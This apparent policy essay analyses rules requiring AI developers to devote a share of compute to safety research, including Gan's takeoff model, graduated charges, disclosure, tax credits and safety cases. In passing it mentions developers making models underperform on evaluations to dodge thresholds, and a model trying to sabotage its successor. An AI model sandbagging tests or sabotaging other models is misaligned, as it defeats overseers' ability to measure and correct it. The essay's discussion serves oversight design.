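| 20% | 30% | 18% | 50% |
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 62% |
| 33.3% | 16.7% | 39% | 79% |

Gan's main results use the 14.8% safety share, which follows from a limit of 11.5% on lost services. Gan chose that limit as a policy setting, so the calculation replaces the choice of a safety share with the choice of an acceptable loss. This is still useful because people can argue more sensibly about how much service to give up than about whether a 20% share sounds responsible.

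### Taking compute from customers or from capabilities research

Gan's paper, a preprint by an economist at Texas A&M University, is mainly about who should give up compute. It models one developer during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can do all of a company's coding and ends when AI outperforms top experts at nearly everything. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI. Both numbers come from the AI Futures Project's worked example, and Gan treats them as a scenario, not an estimate. The regulator tries to reduce this risk without exceeding the limit on lost services or delaying any advance in capability by more than 12 months.

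Taking compute from capabilities research slows that research down, while taking it from customers does not. The slowdown gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability arrives, but it also keeps the developer at each dangerous level for longer and makes customers wait longer for better models. Customers may also wait longer for more compute, since the chips used for capabilities research become available when the takeoff period ends.

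| Rule in Gan's model | Capabilities research | Safety | Customers | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Customers pay, constant shares | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
| Capabilities research pays, constant shares* | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 54.8% |
| Customers pay, with most safety work early | 50% | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52.1% |

*This is the best constant rule if customers can't use the chips that capabilities research frees at the end.

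All three safety rules reduce service to customers by the same amount. At the allocation in the second row, taking a little more compute from capabilities research would reduce the total danger by 25% more than taking it from customers. Which option sacrifices less service depends on how many of the freed chips customers can use immediately. If they can use all of them, delay sacrifices a lot of service, so taking compute from customers sacrifices less. Taking it from capabilities research sacrifices less if customers can use less than about 63.5% of all compute after the takeoff period.

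That threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If capabilities research starts with more than 64% of compute, slowing it sacrifices less than taking compute from customers, however many chips customers can use. Gan cites Anthropic's S-1 filing, which implies that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. On that figure, extra safety compute should come from capabilities research. But the 73% includes free users and the company's own use of its models, so the true research share could be below 64%. If the value of extra compute to customers diminishes more slowly than the square root implies, the safety compute should come from customers' share in both cases.

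Another result supports putting most of an auditor's effort into dual-use work. Gan compared fixed rules under 13 assumptions about how safety research works. In the version where customers can use all the freed chips, not knowing whether safety work also advanced capabilities raised the chance of catastrophe by up to 5.9 percentage points. Learning whether safety research was productive would not have reduced that worst case.

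The model represents rival developers only as a deadline, and it assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period. In one version where danger continues afterwards, the chance of catastrophe is over 99% even with the safety rule. The model is therefore better for comparing rules than for predicting how safe any of them would make us.

### A floor on safety or a cap on capabilities research

When an organisation has only two categories of spending, a floor on one category's share also caps the other's. An AI developer has at least three uses for compute: safety research, capabilities research and serving customers. It can therefore meet a 20% safety floor by serving fewer customers, without cutting capabilities research. It can also meet a cap on capabilities research by renting every spare chip to customers and doing no safety research.

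Supporters of the floor for US health insurers hoped it would lower premiums, but insurers mostly met it by paying more in claims. A government that wants slower capabilities research should therefore limit that research directly. A cap would also be easier to check, because capabilities spending is the larger category, so a small auditing error matters less.

If the aim is more safety research, a floor makes more sense, and research compute is probably the best denominator. If the denominator were all compute, a developer that signed up more customers would have to do more safety research even if it was building nothing new. With research compute as the denominator, the required safety research grows with the research that creates the danger, though the floor does not address the risks of serving more customers.

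A strict cap can also reduce useful work that falls in the capped category. Charities with a 10% or 15% limit on overhead spend less on accounting and computers, and a developer under a tight cap might spend less on security or on testing its own models. The rule should leave security and testing out of the capped category, though it doesn't have to count them as safety research. Separate reporting lines would show whether a developer was cutting them.

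### A fixed share or one that rises with capability

Governments and companies already apply stricter rules to more powerful models. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses systemic risk, and a US executive order, since repealed, set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have frameworks under which new capabilities trigger stronger security and limits on release. A safety spending floor could rise at similar thresholds.

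Gan's model supports spending heavily on safety before the most dangerous stage. Safety knowledge gained early helps at every later stage, and customers lose less from early spending because there is less compute and the models are worse. In the model, the chance of catastrophe was 52.1% when safety work was concentrated at the start, compared with 57.7% for a constant share with the same loss to customers.

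The AI Futures Project puts more weight on slowing down late. It objects that a constant limit on capabilities compute gains most of its extra time while the AI systems that could help with safety research are still weak. Gan's result can accommodate this only if safety research becomes more than about three times as productive over the takeoff period as AI improves. Otherwise, safety's share of compute would not rise relative to customers' share. Gan also assumes that what a developer learns depends on the share of compute it gives to safety, so it learns no more per month from 5% of a huge data centre than from 5% of a small one. If more compute does produce more knowledge, there is less reason to spend early.

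A rising floor would also let regulators test their definitions on a small share first. The AI Futures Project recommends trying a minimum of roughly 5% to 20% now. Regulators could follow both this advice and Gan's by starting low and raising the floor quickly, before AI can automate coding.

The floor shouldn't jump when a model reaches a particular score. If a score of 160 on some capability index raised the floor from 5% to 25%, a developer would want its next model to score 159. The AI Futures Project expects that companies might make their models underperform on purpose, though it thinks auditors could probably detect this, for example by giving the models extra training on the tested tasks. South Korea's safety allowance for building sites avoids such a jump by adding a fixed amount to its lower rate. A safety floor could rise by one percentage point for each point on the index, so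 a developer would gain little by holding a score down by a point.

### One developer under a floor and under a graduated charge

Suppose a developer uses $1 billion of research compute a year, 6% of it for safety, and auditors catch any relabelling. Each percentage point is worth $10 million of compute. Moving the first point from capabilities research to safety costs the developer $1 million in lost business, the second costs $2 million, and so on, because it gives up its least promising projects first. Reaching 20% would cost it $105 million in total. These costs are invented for illustration.

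One option is a 20% floor with a fixed fine. Another is a graduated charge in which the developer pays $7.5 million for each percentage point it falls short of 20%, down to 10%, and $10 million for each point below that. It receives $2.5 million for each point above 20%, up to 30%.

| | 20% floor, $50 million fine | 20% floor, $200 million fine | Graduated charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety share | 6% | 20% | 13% |
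| Cost of moving compute | $0 | $105 million | $28 million |
| Fine or charge | $50 million | $0 | $52.5 million |
| Total cost to the developer | $50 million | $105 million | $80.5 million |

Under the graduated charge, the developer stops at 13% because the next point would cost $8 million and save only $7.5 million. The floor raises spending further if the fine is large enough, but has no effect if it is too small. A regulator won't know the developer's costs in advance, so it may set the fine too low. If every point cost twice as much, reaching 20% would cost $210 million, so the developer would stay at 6% and pay even the $200 million fine. Under the graduated charge, it would still go up to 10%.

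The best evidence for a threshold comes from Chen and colleagues' simulations of the Chinese tax programme, in which a threshold left inspectors with fewer firms to check. That advantage is small for the most advanced AI, because only a handful of companies develop it and inspectors could check them all. A graduated charge gives every developer a reason to relabel other spending as safety spending, wherever the charge starts, so it needs audits as much as a threshold does.

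A graduated charge seems the better choice for a first rule, because it does less damage if the regulator gets the numbers wrong. If the regulator wants to reach 20%, it can raise the charge. At $15 million for each percentage point below 20%, this developer would reach the full 20%. Under Gan's square-root assumption, reducing its capabilities compute from 94% to 80% of the research total would slow capabilities work by only about 8%.

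### The averaging period

An average has to cover enough time to smooth out large training runs. A one-week run that cut the safety share from 6% to 3%, as in the earlier example, would lower the average over a 13-week quarter only to 5.6%.

The three-year average that US regulators use for health insurers would be too long, because it would outlast the 18-month takeoff period in Gan's model. Even a year may be too long when compute grows quickly. If a developer's research compute doubles halfway through the year, the second half counts twice as much as the first in the annual ratio. The developer could devote 2% of its research compute to safety for six months and 11% for the next six, and report 8% for the year. If early safety research is the most valuable, the annual figure would hide low spending when it does the most harm.

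A rolling quarter is a reasonable compromise. The developer could publish figures more often, as Dean and Larsen suggest, without facing a charge for every unusual fortnight.

### Affiliates, contractors and cloud partners

The rule should cover all the compute that a corporate group uses to develop AI, and any that other companies use on its behalf. Charities can lower their overhead ratios by leaving administration to a related organisation, and a developer could similarly lower its reported capabilities spending by having a partner run part of that research. The AI Futures Project describes a less obvious version, in which an outside company uses a developer's model to generate training data and then sells the data to the developer. The developer would appear only to have served a customer. The AI Futures Project would therefore bar developers from buying AI-generated data and from training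 on data from their customers' use.

Measuring the safety share in chip-hours avoids the problem of internal prices, because a developer that rents chips from its parent company can't change the share by changing the rent.

Compute that a developer gives away is harder to classify. The AI Futures Project would let companies meet the safety minimum by donating compute to outside nonprofits, which could help independent researchers a lot. But the California charity that received medicines from its own subsidiaries shows how a group can donate resources to itself. A donation should count only once an independent recipient has used the compute for safety research.

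### Protecting developers already above the floor

After India told firms to spend 2% of their profits on social causes, the largest firms that had been spending more than that cut back towards 2%. A 20% safety floor could likewise lead a developer that already spends 25% to cut back. One of the Institute for Progress (IFP) tests for AI policy covers this kind of concern by requiring that a measure not systematically disadvantage more cautious developers.

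The graduated charge in the example deals with this by paying developers for points above 20%. If a second developer of the same size starts at 22% and faces the same rising cost for each point it adds, it receives $5 million for its current share and gains by raising that share to 24%. The charges that less cautious developers pay could fund these payments. The regulator should also publish each developer's exact share so that outsiders can keep rewarding higher shares.

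The government should also set future increases in advance. If a developer expects its own high figure to become next year's minimum for everyone, it might welcome that because its rivals would have to catch up, or it might keep its figure low to avoid committing to a share it can't sustain.

### Disclosure without a required share

Developers could simply publish their safety shares and let others judge them. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, recommends that companies share much more about how they automate AI research and manage the risks. It would leave most of this voluntary and require disclosure on only a few subjects, including risk management and incidents. It cites the FRONTIER Act, a US bill from July 2026 that would require developers to report confidentially on the catastrophic risks of their internal models and to give notice of critical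 incidents within 72 hours. A safety share would fit well in such reports.

Disclosure costs little and would provide the data needed for any later minimum spending requirement, but on its own it might not change much. Evidence from charities suggests that most donors didn't know what share their favourite charity spent on overhead, while managers who thought the figure mattered found ways to make it look lower.

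Voluntary promises look even weaker. The Future of Life Institute reported that the largest developers had weakened important safety commitments, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute grades developers much as raters grade charities, and its highest grade was a C+, for Anthropic. In September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that covers internal controls and outside audits but sets no share of compute for safety. David Robinson, a former safety leader at OpenAI, called it "no substitute for hard law" in the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls for the industry to police itself* (2026).

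Companies that agreed on a floor among themselves could also face legal challenges under competition law. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* describes a lawsuit accusing four developers of illegally agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. The Accord's provision for regular meetings on safety standards might give them some protection, but that is uncertain. A floor set by law would avoid the problem.

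Such a law would be hard to pass in the United States. After the November 2026 elections, Wiblin argued in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that a strong AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes it needs to avoid a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, which he considers much harder. He sees signs that compulsory incident reports and whistleblower protection have enough support. Whistleblowers would also help enforce a spending rule, because they can report research that a company left out of its logs.

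### A tax credit for spending more than last year

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* proposes a 25% tax credit for safety and security research by developers that spend more on it than they did the year before. They would have to publish their findings, with some redactions, and maintain a public policy for managing risk. The credit would expire after ten years.

A credit for raising safety spending above last year's level rewards developers however much they already spend. But when budgets are growing, developers can easily beat last year's figure. Suppose a developer's research budget doubles from $1 billion to $2 billion and its safety share falls from 6% to 4%. Its safety spending still rises from $60 million to $80 million, so a 25% credit on the increase would pay it $5 million even though its safety share fell by a third.

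A baseline that moves every year also weakens the incentive. If the credit covers only the increase, an extra $10 million of safety spending earns $2.5 million this year but raises next year's baseline by $10 million. A developer that would have claimed the credit next year anyway loses $2.5 million then, so it gains only the use of that money for a year. The proposal doesn't specify whether the credit covers only the increase or all qualifying spending. Covering all of it would create a notch, because a developer that raised its spending even slightly above $60 million would receive a credit of about $15 million.

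Both problems would shrink if the credit rewarded developers for raising their safety share above its level in a fixed base year, but developers could still relabel other spending as safety. The proposal's eight qualifying areas include data privacy, fairness and research on how people work with AI, which cover a lot of ordinary product work. Among Chinese firms that joined the research tax programme, relabelled costs made up about a quarter of reported research spending, even though tax inspectors had a long-established idea of what counted as research.

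### Adequate resources, safety cases and liability

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is looser. Companies that sign it agree to give the people responsible for managing serious risks adequate resources, including staff, money and compute, but the code sets no percentage. This suits companies with different models and risks, and it doesn't favour projects that use a lot of compute. But almost any budget can be called adequate until something goes wrong. Regulators could borrow from California, where utilities must explain large differences between authorised and actual safety spending. A developer would state in advance what its safety teams needed and later report what they got. Its reports would then show when a team had to do without compute, as Leike said his sometimes did at OpenAI.

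Instead of measuring spending, a regulator could assess the danger directly, using safety cases. A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to build or use. In the AI Futures Project's version, independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk of each company's planned work, and the government would set a limit. Its illustrative limit is about 1% existential risk per company per month. This is far higher than the risk allowed in US aviation, where the limit on a catastrophic failure is one in a billion per flight-hour. The group thinks even 1% might be very hard to achieve.

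Safety cases reward things that a spending ratio misses, such as withdrawing a model that has tried to sabotage its successor or choosing a slower design that people can understand. They also let capabilities research speed up when there is good evidence that it is safe. But they depend on assessors' judgement. Companies will press for lenient estimates, and a government could use a subjective test to punish a company it dislikes. The AI Futures Project also worries that limits on near-term risk would give companies too little reason to do long-term alignment research. A modest spending floor could provide that incentive, so the two approaches may work better together than either would alone.

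Liability leaves the spending decision to the developer and makes it pay for any harm it causes. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* include strict liability for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Under strict liability, an injured person doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless. A developer facing the full cost of accidents should choose useful safety work over work that only improves its spending ratio. This works only for harms the developer can afford to pay for. If a company worth $500 billion caused $5 trillion of damage, it could pay for only a tenth of it. Nobody could collect damages after a catastrophe that ended human control.

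### If safety research lacks people more than compute

Some safety research depends more on people than on chips. A developer with 50 safety researchers and plenty of chips might meet a compute floor by running bigger experiments that teach the researchers little. Leike's complaint suggests that compute has been scarce for at least one important team, but he made it in 2024, and teams differ in which resources they lack.

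The rule can allow for this by counting some other contributions, such as salaries for additional safety researchers or grants to outside groups. Converting them into compute at market prices would bring back the problems of measuring the safety share in money, so it would be simpler to limit them to a fixed part of the requirement. AI systems may also make people less of a constraint, if a safety researcher can turn more compute into more research by directing many AI agents.

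Gan's model suggests that if most safety learning needs no dedicated compute, giving safety teams more chips achieves little, but slowing capabilities research still gives them more time. When Gan raised the share of safety learning that needs no dedicated compute from half to nine-tenths, it became better to take chips from capabilities research than from customers, however many chips customers could use. A shortage of researchers is therefore a good objection to a high compute floor, but it also strengthens the case for slowing capabilities research.

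### If the money doesn't make AI safer

A developer can spend 20% of its research compute on honest, well-documented safety work and learn nothing useful. In Gan's model, permanently moving compute from capabilities research to safety research that produces no knowledge raises the danger, because the developer spends longer at each risky level. Real safety research has presumably taught developers something, but nobody has measured how much danger a chip-hour of it removes.

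South Korea has required safety spending on building sites for decades, but researchers still disagree about how much it has reduced accidents. A regulator of AI developers should therefore collect evidence on results from the start. It could apply the rule to some developers before others and compare how often the two groups' models fail tests that the developers haven't seen. With so few companies, this comparison couldn't prove much, but it would be better than looking only at the trend for the whole industry.

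The regulator should also ask what safety work the developer did with its compute. If a developer planned to test 40 versions of a model for deception and tested 25, it should explain the difference even if it met the floor. If it found a more efficient method and tested all 40 with half the compute, a graduated charge would penalise it for using less. The regulator could let it keep credit for the original budget for a year, provided that it published the method for other developers to use.
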